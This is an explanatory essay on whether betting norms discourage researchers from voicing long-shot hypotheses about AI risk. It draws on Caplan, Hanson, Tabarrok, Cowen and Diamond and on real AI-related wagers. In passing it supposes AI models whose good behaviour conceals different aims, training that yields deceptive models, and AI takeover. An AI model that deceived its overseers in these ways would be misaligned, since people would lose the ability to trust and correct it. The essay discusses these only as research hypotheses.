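# Do betting norms suppress valuable contrarian views about AI risk?

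## Betting norms, odds and long-shot hypotheses

A betting norm is the expectation that people who make a claim about the world will bet on it, refine it or withdraw it. Some version of this norm exists in several overlapping communities that discuss AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will do harm on a very large scale. Its defenders see it as a check on empty talk. Critics worry that it discourages people from raising ideas that are probably wrong but would matter a lot if they were right. Quite a few ideas about AI risk fit this description, so a dispute that began among economists now also involves people who work on AI risk.

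### Where people expect bets

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (2009) in reply to his colleague Tyler Cowen. Cowen had attributed to Caplan the view that scholars should be ashamed if they do not bet publicly on their views, and feared that such a requirement would become a tax on ideas. Caplan later wrote the norm as a pledge in *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), a post on Econlib's economics blog: "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." People who take the oath also promise to give a probability whenever anyone asks for one, and to state any reservations when they make a bet rather than after they lose it. Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath was wrong.

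That same year the economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), published on Marginal Revolution. The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the favourite for re-election, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times objected. Tabarrok wanted the Times to go further and stake part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing his side at random and telling him which side he had only after the election. A pundit could accept such a bet without being sure who would win, as long as he believed the probability he had given.

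The rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in sound reasoning and often in AI, took up betting on its forum, LessWrong. According to LessWrong's reference page *Betting*, the site has "a culture of betting", in which people should generally either accept a proposed bet or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, with exceptions such as when they doubt the other side will pay. Bettors also have to turn a vague belief into a claim with a clear resolution, meaning that a rule fixed in advance settles the bet. Members have offered wagers on how soon human-level AI will arrive, on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on UFOs.

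Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, overlap heavily with that crowd. According to the EA Forum's *Betting*, they use bets to signal how strongly they hold a view, to find the point a disagreement depends on, or to challenge a critic they think insincere. In June 2024, Vasco Grilo announced there that he had bet Greg Colbourn €10,000 that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported a smaller bet with Colbourn, on terms he had first agreed with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan has paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

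AI forecasters also invite bets. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, then asked sceptics to challenge it and soon confirmed two bets. One is an even $100 bet on whether AI will reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. In the other, Jan Kulveit will win $100 if *AI 2027* proves less accurate than an older scenario by one of the same authors, and lose $800 if it doesn't.

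Much of the pressure to bet is social, and money is seldom the main thing at stake. One contributor to Econlib complained that many people take a refusal to bet as a sign that the stated belief was never sincere. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A bet is a tax on nonsense* thought that most bets in the rationalist community were small and symbolic relative to the bettors' incomes. That is one person's impression, and Grilo's €10,000 is an exception, but the hundred-dollar wagers fit it.

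People often confuse the betting norm with the softer expectation that forecasters have a track record, a public history of forecasts or bets that others use to judge their reliability. A forecaster can build one without an opponent or a stake. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for Planned Obsolescence, registered predictions about 2025 in December 2024 and later graded herself in public. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and far too low for AI companies' revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion and the resolvers reported as $30.5 billion. Her forecasts for the end of 2026 included several outcomes she thought unlikely, such as nearly full automation of AI research and development (10%) and an unrecoverable loss of control over AI (0.5%). She could publish those numbers without anyone supposing she believed either would happen.

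People can easily slip from one expectation to the other. One reader answered Cotra's list by offering to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. Bets also add up to a track record. Caplan conceded on Econlib (2017) that a single win shows little, but he thought that someone who wins fourteen bets out of fourteen almost certainly knows more than the people on the other side. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has since built a collection of questions around Caplan's bets.

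### Odds, implied probability and expected value

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) announced a bet on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as any two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Abramovitch would pay Remmelt $25,000 if there was a crash, and Remmelt would pay Abramovitch $5,000 if there wasn't.

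A person's credence is the probability that person gives to a claim. Remmelt's credence in winning was about 25%, and Abramovitch put the same event at about 4%. The odds are the ratio of the stakes, here 5 to 1 against a crash. The implied probability is the credence at which a bet on given terms breaks even, and to find it one divides a side's own stake by the whole pot: 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.67%. Expected value is the average gain a bettor should expect, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

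- Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = +$2,500
- Abramovitch: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = +$3,800

Both men expected to profit, because the implied probability lay between their credences. Remmelt bet on a crash even though he thought that a crash, as they had defined it, would probably not happen. He later lowered his credence to about one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, and granted that the bet now favoured Abramovitch. By early 2026 the outcome was nearly certain. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and that both AI companies had probably passed their 2026 thresholds as well, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

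The bets a person accepts are an imperfect guide to their credence. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, lists reasons for caution, for instance that the person taking the other side may know something you don't, and that people sometimes bet to make a point or for fun. Remmelt also treated his wager as a hedge. He planned to spend any winnings on organising communities to resist weakened AI companies, so a dollar was worth more to him after a crash than without one. A bettor in that position may reasonably accept terms that his credence alone would not justify.

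### How likely, how important, how worth investigating

A long shot is a hypothesis that even its advocate thinks is probably false, but that would matter greatly if true. Arguments about long shots go wrong when people fail to distinguish how likely the hypothesis is, how valuable it would be if true, and how valuable it is to investigate. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, illustrates these differences well because some researchers give separate numbers for them.

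In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explained why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to explain neural networks' behaviour from their inner workings, rather than rely on the usual method of running them and seeing what happens. Developers could use such explanations to predict when a model that behaves well in training will stop doing so, and to train against that failure. The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first, which Christiano thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not too much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

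The 10% figure is the chance that ARC's programme succeeds. Christiano thinks success would be transformative and would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But he estimates that the work might reduce that risk by only a couple of per cent over the next few years, say from 20% to 19.6%. If success removed the whole 20% risk and could come only from ARC's current work, a 10% chance of success would reduce the risk by two percentage points, compared with 0.4 in Christiano's example. His figure is presumably lower because success would leave some risk and some of the progress might have come anyway. He still regards the work as an exceptional opportunity that the safety community undervalues. It also helps that ARC would have a significant probability of recognising failure within six to twelve months.

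Others rate the same hypothesis lower. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* after becoming "very skeptical" of its viability. Christiano has since replied that the plan is now bolder and easier to falsify. Even the sceptical researcher saw a decent chance that the work would produce some useful empirical technique along the way. So a person can think a hypothesis very probably false and still want someone to investigate it, partly for benefits that don't depend on its being true.

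Another minority hypothesis comes from AE Studio, a software consultancy with an alignment team. The company proposes to work out how human brains reliably produce empathy and other prosocial behaviour, and to build AI systems on those mechanisms. It grants that current models of human prosociality are far from perfect. More broadly, AE Studio argues that any single neglected approach is unlikely to be the answer, but that trying many of them greatly raises the odds of finding one that works. If ten approaches each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, though it would be lower if they tended to fail together. Funding all ten could therefore be sensible even though each one would probably fail.

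### A dissenter at 10%, her field at 1%

Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis about AI risk has a 10% chance of being true, and her colleagues think it has a 1% chance. Her odds are 9 to 1 against, and theirs are 99 to 1 against. They all expect the hypothesis to be false, so anyone who asked them for a yes or a no would hear "no" from everyone and might conclude that there was nothing to argue about.

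Suppose the hypothesis, if true, means a loss of 1,000 units of whatever people care about, and an inquiry that uses 50 units would prevent the whole loss. At her credence of 10%, the inquiry saves 100 units on average and is well worth doing, but at the field's 1% it saves only 10 and is not. Nothing in this example shows that she is right, and 1% may well be the better estimate. Still, the tenfold difference affects what people should do, and they will miss it if they discuss only whether each side believes the hypothesis.

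Her community might test the disagreement in one of three ways. In an even-odds bet, both sides stake the same amount, so a side expects to profit only if its credence in its own claim is above 50%, and hers is not. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true credence. In a subsidized market, a sponsor accepts an expected loss to pay traders for information, which can include evidence that an unlikely event is more likely than the price implies.

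The norm looks very different depending on what kind of betting people have in mind. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected to pressure on intellectuals to bet partly because "even odds are the personal-betting default". He thought prediction markets were less harmful but doubted that anyone would subsidize them enough. Caplan's oath, however, asks for probabilities, and Tabarrok wanted bets at the odds a pundit's own model implies. The AI wagers above include stakes of 5 to 1 and 8 to 1 as well as $100 each way. The norm therefore doesn't require even odds in principle, but how often people end up betting at even odds in practice is important for someone who gives a hypothesis a 10% chance.

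### What "suppress" could mean

A betting norm could suppress a dissenter's view by keeping her silent. If she thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being true and expects someone to ask her to bet on it, she may decide not to bring it up. This effect is the hardest to observe because it leaves no post, wager or forecast behind.

She might instead speak and find that listeners discount her views. They may take her refusal of an even-odds bet as a sign of insincerity, which is what the Econlib contributor complained about, or decide she is unreliable because a string of her unlikely hypotheses proved false. Track records are meant to lead to some discounting, but it becomes suppression when listeners mark her down because hypotheses she herself called improbable didn't come true.

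Betting norms might also lead people to abandon work on long-shot hypotheses. A researcher might move to a safer topic, a student might choose another supervisor, or a funder might decline a proposal. This need not follow from public silence or lost arguments, because a researcher can stay silent in public and continue in private, or lose every argument on a forum and keep her grant. Such work is also neglected for reasons unrelated to betting. AE Studio, for example, attributes the neglect of its favoured approaches to talent and funding being concentrated on a few consensus agendas, and to researchers in the field knowing more mathematics and computer science than cognitive science.

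These effects count against betting norms only if some of the views that disappear had value. Caplan and Tabarrok want some talk to stop. The question is whether the norms also discourage views like the dissenter's, where the advocate has honestly stated a low credence and the idea would be worth investigating even at that credence.

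## The case that betting gives dissenters a hearing

Defenders of betting norms think a researcher who gives her hypothesis a 10% chance has little to fear, because the norms penalize her only if she claims more than she believes. They also think betting can help her get a hearing, because colleagues who might ignore her argument have a financial reason to respond to a bet on terms they consider foolish.

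### A tax on exaggeration

Tabarrok argued on Marginal Revolution that a bet is a tax on bullshit. Betting costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest speaker, he reasoned, so people who are willing to bet signal that they mean what they say. Suppose a pundit announces a 75% chance that a candidate will win but privately believes 60%. If he backs the candidate at his announced odds in a bet with a $100 pot, he pays $75 for something he thinks is worth $60, so he expects to lose $15. A pundit who really believed 75% would expect to break even on either side of the bet.

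Exaggeration costs the dishonest pundit money, though, only if someone else picks his side of the bet. If he could choose, he would expect to gain $15 by betting against the candidate. If a coin toss decided his side, as Tabarrok suggested for Silver, his expected gains and losses would cancel out, and he would face only somewhat larger swings. He pays the tax when an opponent suspects that 75% is too high and makes him back his own claim.

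The same arithmetic applies to an unlikely hypothesis. A researcher who says it has a 10% chance of being true, and believes that, expects to break even betting on it at 9 to 1. If she says 50% to get attention and has to bet at those odds, she expects to lose $40 on a $100 pot. Her expected loss depends on the gap between the probability she states and the one she believes, so she can bet on a very improbable hypothesis at her honest odds without expecting to lose money.

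Caplan's Bettor's Oath has much the same effect. Someone who has declared that a training method will produce deceptive models can answer a challenge by saying that there is a 10% chance it will. This refines her claim, which is enough to keep the oath, and she doesn't have to drop the idea. When Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath was wrong, a reader at Econlib asked whether he would offer 32 to 1, which is almost exactly fair odds. The reader was joking, but the exchange shows how the norm is meant to treat a long shot. The speaker gives a small probability, and the listener asks for matching odds. When Cowen complained about a tax on ideas, Caplan replied on his blog, Bet On It, that the norm taxes people who think out loud and then won't back down when they receive constructive criticism.

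In *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, also on Bet On It, Caplan imagined a world in which everyone accepted the norm and laughed at public figures who refused to bet large sums on their literal statements. Someone who wanted to invade a country might then have to argue that invading would cut the risk of disaster from 54% to 52%. A dissenter could do well in that world, because other people would make less confident claims and her 10% would seem less weak by comparison. But Caplan also thinks that honest, modest arguments leave most people unmoved. He welcomes this because he is a libertarian who believes that big government depends on hyperbole, but a researcher seeking funding for an inquiry has less reason to. Caplan was writing about voters, though, and effective altruists may be easier to persuade because they often multiply small probabilities by large stakes.

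### Hanson's argument about academic credit

Robin Hanson made a more ambitious case, that bets should replace part of the way academics earn their reputations. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) began with the complaint that universities reward people for being popular when they should reward them for being right. Reviewers and hiring committees go by what insiders think today, so an idea that later proves correct does little for an outsider who has already failed to get tenure. Hanson asked readers to imagine manufacturers choosing new products in the same way, with anonymous makers of similar products judging them at no risk to themselves.

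He then asked how academics should earn credit. An academic deserves little credit for a conclusion that everyone already accepts. She deserves more if the conclusion is surprising and her evidence wins everyone over, and Hanson thought peer review could handle that case. The harder case is when people see her evidence and still disagree. If she turns out to be right, she and anyone who supported her early should get credit. But academics could then collect credit by backing every odd claim, so they must also lose some when they are wrong. Hanson concluded that the ratio of possible loss to possible gain should depend on how unusual the position is.

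A dissenter who bets at long odds can be wrong most of the time without losing credit overall. If the going price implies a probability *p*, someone who backs the claim risks *p* to gain 1 − *p*. At 20%, the dissenter risks $20 to gain $80, and her opponent risks $80 to gain $20. If she backs many claims at that price, she breaks even when one in five comes true. At even odds, she would need half of them to come true.

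Around 1651, chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept out of teaching, proposed a wager of 300 florins to their rivals. The two sides would divide several hundred patients between them by lot and compare the number of funerals. Hanson proposed a modern version, which he called "idea futures", with public markets on disputed scientific questions. Traders would buy and sell coupons that pay a fixed sum if a claim proves true, so a price of $3.20 for a $10 coupon would imply a probability of 32%. Journalists would report the price as the current academic consensus, and people would expect academics to back their claims with at least token bets. Funding agencies could subsidize questions they wanted answered.

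Hanson saw that a demand for bets might discourage creativity. He wrote that if people had to bet on every idea they voiced, they would be more reluctant to think up wild ones, most of which are bad. He hoped to ask for bets only from those who insist that others should agree with them, not from those who merely offer an interesting idea. Someone who expects an idea to prove wrong but to inspire useful work could bet on the useful work, although Hanson admitted that judges would find this bet harder to settle. These allowances would protect much of what a dissenter whose estimate is 10% wants to say. They would protect her less once she asks colleagues to change their plans, because she is then claiming that 10% is right and their 1% is wrong.

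### Wegener's offer

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an intellectual outcast in 1930, about thirty years before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Hanson suspected that some geologists had found it plausible all along but thought that saying so would damage their careers.

In Hanson's alternative history, Wegener opens a market on his theory, with an official body of geologists to judge it in perhaps a century. He offers to bet a token amount at odds of 1 to 4, which implies that the theory has at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents must either let the offer stand, and so accept the estimate and what it implies about the importance of his research, or bet enough to push the price down towards "impossible". Hanson thought they could no longer suppress Wegener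 with silence or ridicule.

Wegener could then raise his stake and push the price back up. Hanson hoped Wegener's opponents would think a little harder each time before answering. Anyone who privately found the theory plausible could profit by joining him. Researchers would have a reason to look for evidence, since whoever traded first on a new finding would make money. As the evidence came in, the price would rise, and Wegener or his children could sell their coupons without waiting for the judges. Hanson granted that the money wouldn't make up for years of neglect.

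Much depends on whether opponents bother to bet against the dissenter. Suppose a geologist gives the theory a 1% chance and takes the other side of a $100 coupon priced at 20%. He puts up $80 and expects to get back $99, a gain of about 24%. If he has to wait a century for the verdict, that comes to roughly 0.2% a year on top of whatever the stake earns in the meantime. He could easily decide that this isn't worth his time. Hanson recognised the problem, and noted that a trader might even keep a long-term price wrong in the hope that others would give up first.

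So the geologist needs a motive besides profit. Hanson's scheme gives him one, because in it journalists and policymakers treat the market price as the consensus of his field. If he does nothing, the public hears that geologists give continental drift a 20% chance. If journalists and policymakers didn't treat the price this way, he could ignore Wegener's offer as easily as he ignored Wegener's book.

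Hanson gives the real example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who couldn't interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles. From June 1988 he bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds from the British meteorological service. According to Hanson, Corbyn made 25 bets a month over one six-month period, won 80% of them and earned an average return of more than 90% per bet. After these losses, the bookmaker changed its odds. Hanson thought Corbyn had earned a hearing, but the meteorological service still refused to take him seriously or make even a token bet against him.

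Corbyn's winning record probably reflected more than luck, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson put the probability of such a run happening by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were, and weather bets in the same month may well win or lose together. Even if Corbyn could beat the odds, his theory of weather cycles might still be wrong. The bets were also fairly close to even. If the odds were similar on every bet, an 80% success rate and a 90% return imply a probability of about 42% for each. Corbyn could build a record within months because he had many such questions that settled quickly, whereas Wegener had one question and a very long wait. Researchers with an unlikely hypothesis about AI risk are usually closer to Wegener's position.

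### Does a willingness to bet persuade?

Hanson later gave a simpler defense of betting that did not need a market. In *Bets Argue*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compared bets to arguments, saying that people spend time and effort on arguments to persuade others and could spend money on bets for the same reason. Other things being equal, people who believe a claim more strongly will stake more on it, so it is reasonable to change one's view somewhat after seeing how much someone is willing to bet. In a follow-up, *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, he added that norms of respecting bets would reduce insincere claims, and wondered why such norms were so rare.

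Defenders of betting don't think people's investments could replace bets. Tabarrok pointed out in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that the world has far more possible futures than assets, so a portfolio reveals a few coarse beliefs at best. It is hard to think of a share that would pay out only if one particular account of AI deception were correct.

Caplan makes a larger claim in *The Silence of the Bets*, that bets are a very good way of finding out what people really think and who is right. Some commenters on *Bets Argue* doubted that bets reveal even what people think, because someone who knows that bets persuade can gain influence by betting on a claim they don't believe. Their better objection was that a bet is weak evidence of who is right. One compared an engineer who draws a circuit and bets that it works with another who supplies a competent analysis of their circuit. The commenter argued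 that the bet tells a buyer very little by comparison, and might even suggest that the first engineer has no analysis to offer. Another commenter observed that nobody shows stronger belief than a suicide bomber, whose death is still weak evidence about the afterlife.

Most people would take notice if they learned that a famous investor had quietly bought shares in a company, but that is because of the investor's past success. An unknown researcher has no such record. In the earlier example, her colleagues would need to raise their credence from 1% to 5% before the inquiry was worthwhile. A bet alone could move them that far only if they thought her about five times as likely to offer it if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. Her sincerity can't plausibly justify a ratio that high, since people sincerely believe all sorts of false things. An offer to bet might still persuade a colleague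 to read her paper, and the evidence in it could then raise the colleague's credence further.

### What a bet on a long shot needs

In August 2026 five people made a real bet at the odds Hanson had imagined for Wegener. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on very fast US economic growth, while Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, which implies a probability of 20%. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok recalled his old slogan and said he didn't think either side was bullshitting. He would side with Moll, but he called the disagreement genuine and important, which is about as good a hearing as people with an unlikely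 view can expect from someone who rejects it.

The bet needed an opponent, and in this case the sceptic, Moll, made the original proposal. Ho put up $200,000 of the $240,000. A less well-known advocate might not find an opponent, and Hanson advised people to refuse when a stranger offers a bet on an oddball subject, because the offer suggests a trick. He thought this was less of a danger in markets on existing controversies, but that is little help to someone with a new hypothesis, and the Wegener story assumes that traders will turn up.

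The growth bettors negotiated on X for about a day before they agreed on the odds. Hanson's market would make this easier, because Wegener could name a price and anyone who disagreed could trade against it without negotiating.

Settling a bet is harder. The growth bettors chose an official data series, ruled out rebounds from recessions, provided for close calls and specified that only humans count as population, but they left the choice of an arbiter for later. Many hypotheses about AI risk, such as the hypothesis that a model's good behaviour conceals different aims, can't be checked against anything like an official GDP series. Hanson assumed that geologists would eventually agree about continental drift, and that traders could sell their coupons long before then. He conceded that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying most of civilization, since they might not trust the banks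 to survive, or on technology making everyone too rich to care about money. Some AI scenarios have the same drawbacks.

Caplan's solution for bets on the end of the world is to have the optimist pay first. The pessimist has extra money to spend if the world ends, and otherwise repays the optimist with a profit. This works well for a pessimist who is fairly sure of doom. Colbourn received $250 and will owe double that if he loses, so he breaks even, ignoring interest, at a 50% credence in doom. Someone with a 10% credence would break even by repaying about $278, equivalent to borrowing at roughly 3% a year after inflation. She might accept those terms just because she wanted a loan, so an observer would learn almost nothing about AI from her acceptance.

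Bettors also need money, or at least a name that others trust. The growth bettors put nothing in escrow and rely on honour and reputation. Hanson wanted token stakes to be enough, and found it hard to imagine a debater who couldn't risk $10 a year. He also had a plan for markets too small to pay a judge. If a $10 pot could spare only $1 for a judge who charged $5, the organisers would gamble the whole pot at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If they won, they could pay the judge, and if they lost, they wouldn't need one because the coupons would be worthless.

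Small stakes raise a further difficulty. In a comment thread at Econlib (2016), one reader thought it didn't matter that the sums were trivial, because the real penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation. Another replied that bettors who take Caplan's oath promise not to shame the loser. If the first reader is right that humiliation is the real penalty, fair odds don't solve the problem for a dissenter who gives her view a 10% chance of being correct, because she expects to lose in public nine times out of ten.

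### Hanson and Caplan in 2026

Hanson still believes in speculative markets. In *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*, Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026) discussed them as one of the most powerful tools people have for pooling information. But in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he said Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big prediction platforms, were "a long way from where I'm hoping to go". Their revenue comes mostly from traders who want fun or a hedge, and he wants people who need information to pay for it. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) put sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Hanson has also come to think the most valuable markets are those that inform a particular decision, which is where a long shot would matter most.

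He thinks some of the hostility to these markets comes from snobbery, because people of low status can help set prices that compete with the judgement of prestigious professionals. Markets are indeed open to outsiders in a way that journals often aren't. But the Wegener story requires experts to treat the prices as the consensus of their field, and they generally don't. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found some climate bets reasonably close to experts' estimates. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage thought Polymarket's bets on a virus reflected something about how the public feels. An expert who sees a price as a sign of public feeling can leave it uncorrected without conceding anything.

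Caplan scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction, but he called Colbourn brave for betting on it and gave him a post of his own. Nobody else had tried to make that bet with him since Yudkowsky. Caplan also said he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This criticism has some force against someone who is nearly certain of doom. But someone who puts the risk at 10% should expect a 90% chance of being alive and in debt, so her decision not to borrow is consistent with her stated estimate.

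## The case that betting pressure suppresses long shots

Critics doubt that honest odds would protect a dissenter as well as Hanson and Caplan suppose. Some object only to even-odds wagers, which they think people default to when they bet with each other. Others object to any pressure on thinkers to bet, whatever the odds.

### Cowen's tax on ideas

In March 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast, which Mankiw thought was too optimistic, and Krugman refused. In *Must you bet your views?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Tyler Cowen shared Mankiw's doubts about the forecast but defended people who would rather not bet and warned of a "tax upon ideas".

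Cowen's worry was partly practical. He blogged about hundreds of economic policy questions, often with a prediction, and hundreds of readers might want to bet with him. If each bet took an hour to negotiate, three hundred would take up nearly two months of working time, even at fair odds. This burden is heaviest for people who produce many ideas. Cowen also changed his mind often and did not want to trade actively to keep his bets in line with his views.

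Caplan's initial reaction was that the norm taxes false ideas. He then granted that it also taxes thinking out loud, which is roughly what Cowen had said. He finally narrowed the tax to people who won't back down after constructive criticism.

That last step is a good answer to a charge of exaggeration. It works less well for a researcher who gives her hypothesis 10% when her colleagues give it 1%. She has heard their criticism and still thinks 10% is right, so she has no exaggeration to retract. She can satisfy Caplan by betting at 9 to 1, provided someone offers her those odds. If her colleagues offer only an even-odds bet, she will have to refuse, and an onlooker may take her for one of the stubborn people Caplan wanted to tax.

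Cowen had also asked how scholars would feel about having to publish their investments, which he called their real bets. Caplan replied, much as Tabarrok did later, that a wager can isolate one question that a portfolio would combine with many others. When Cowen repeated the challenge, Caplan described his own portfolio on Econlib (2009), though he admitted that even an avid bettor might worry about scam artists or a disapproving spouse. Disclosing his portfolio cleared him of hypocrisy, but it didn't answer the objection that betting takes time.

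The economist Barkley Rosser, commenting on Caplan's post, did not object to friendly bets on carefully chosen terms, but he thought that challenges like Mankiw's were often macho posturing that shuts down debate. He thought the real argument was about whether the government's stimulus would work, and that Mankiw had equated success with hitting an optimistic forecast. Krugman could expect growth to fall a little short of the forecast and still say that the stimulus had worked. Another reader objected that Krugman and Mankiw had been arguing about the forecast all along. Whoever was right, people with unlikely hypotheses do risk being challenged to bet on a claim they didn't make. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that a training method produces deceptive models may be challenged to bet that somebody will catch one by next year, which is less likely.

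Cowen later argued that science, journalism and corporate innovation had done well for a long time, mostly without small personal bets and sometimes while banning them. Hanson replied in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, that existing institutions deserve some deference but are surely not the best possible. He thought people should be suspicious of institutions that seem to discourage truth-telling, as they would be of a restaurant that hid things from an inspector. Cowen's examples show that good ideas can thrive without bets, but not that bets would hurt them, because few fields have tried betting. Hanson's comparison works only if people who decline to bet have something to hide, and Cowen had given an ordinary reason for declining.

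### Diamond on even odds and conformity

Cowen worried about ideas in general, but the argument about unlikely ideas comes from the Overcoming Bias commenter who called even odds the default in personal betting. The commenter was almost certainly Stephen R. Diamond, a former appellate lawyer with a doctorate in psychology, because he refers readers to his own essays, and these match the ones on Diamond's blog, Juridical Coherence (2011).

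Diamond claimed that an idea everyone else thinks is wrong is usually more valuable than one that nearly everyone accepts. Two people betting on such an idea could negotiate the odds, but he thought they would seldom agree on suitable ones and would tend to stake equal amounts. Someone who expects to bet at even odds will do better with ideas that already seem likely, so Diamond concluded that pressure to accept bets encourages conformism. He objected less to prediction markets, because they pay more for a correct idea when fewer people believe it. A trader who buys at 5% gets back 20 times her stake if she is right, while one who buys at 80% gets back 1.25 times hers.

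Caplan tweeted that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth". Diamond's interpretation was that anyone defending a long shot is too sensible to accept a bet at even odds.

Diamond's claim about value needs qualifying, because being unpopular doesn't make an idea valuable. But if a rejected idea is true, people have more to gain from learning it because they haven't yet acted on it. In *Crazy New Ideas*, Graham (2021) makes the narrower, more defensible claim that most implausible-sounding ideas are bad, but that one from a reasonable expert in the field deserves attention because the expert knows how it sounds and proposes it anyway. Diamond also gave markets too much credit when he wrote that they reward ideas roughly according to their usefulness. Traders profit by being right when others are wrong, and a claim priced at 5% pays the same whether it concerns human extinction or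 the name of the next chatbot.

He may have overstated how firmly people stick to even odds, too. In the same debate, Carden (2013) proposed a bet on whether there would be a betting norm in ten years, and wanted odds for taking the "yes" side. A reader of Econlib (2013) pointed out that someone who believed in September 2012 that Mitt Romney would win the presidency should still have turned down an even-money bet, because a prediction market would have given him better terms. So refusing even odds is weak evidence about a person's sincerity, even when their credence is above 50%. But both men evidently understood odds, and the people who challenge a researcher to bet may not.

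### Opinion and belief

Diamond thought that betting would do harm even at fair odds, because people sensibly bet on their beliefs but should put forward their opinions in scientific debate. Writing on Juridical Coherence, he defined a belief as what a person holds true, all things considered, and an opinion as what she would hold true if she set aside her reliance on other people's beliefs.

He illustrated the difference with ten equally capable people who guess the number of marbles in a fish bowl. The average of their guesses is more reliable than any one guess, so a person who guesses higher than the rest should lower her belief to the average but still announce her original guess. Suppose nine people guess 100 and she guesses 200, which makes the average 110. If she announces 110 instead of 200, the average of the announced guesses is only 101, and the group loses most of her information.

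In March 2011, on Juridical Coherence, Diamond called conformists, who always defer before they speak, "useless deliberators", though he allowed that their beliefs don't necessarily go far wrong. He thought fanatics make the opposite mistake of holding their opinions with the confidence that only a belief deserves. He tried to apply this to himself in the Overcoming Bias thread, where he admitted that he was probably wrong about infinity and could hardly be right about cosmology, but found his arguments so elegant that he sometimes caught himself thinking he must be right.

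The researcher with the unlikely hypothesis may be in a similar position. Her own analysis might point to 40%, but she lowers her estimate to 10% out of respect for her colleagues' views. A bet at 9 to 1 would record only the 10%, but her colleagues need the 40% if they want to learn from her.

She could say both that her own analysis points to 40% and that she would bet only at 10%. This would solve most of Diamond's problem, as long as listeners kept the two numbers apart and didn't hold her to the wrong one. It would also address a weakness in his position, which is that someone who argues for opinions but never says what she would bet can always say afterwards that she didn't really believe them.

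### Yudkowsky's record

The same distinction came up in a 2022 dispute over AI risk, this time about track records. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, thought this was frightening some people more than it should. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

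As evidence, Garfinkel listed predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered overconfident. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with a key insight and little computing power. Progress since then has relied on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel considered the predictions about nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's team fairly clear misses and the basement scenario more disputable.

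He openly acknowledged that he had cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often pointed out his own successes. Still, a list of misses can't show how Yudkowsky compares with other people, only that he has sometimes been badly overconfident.

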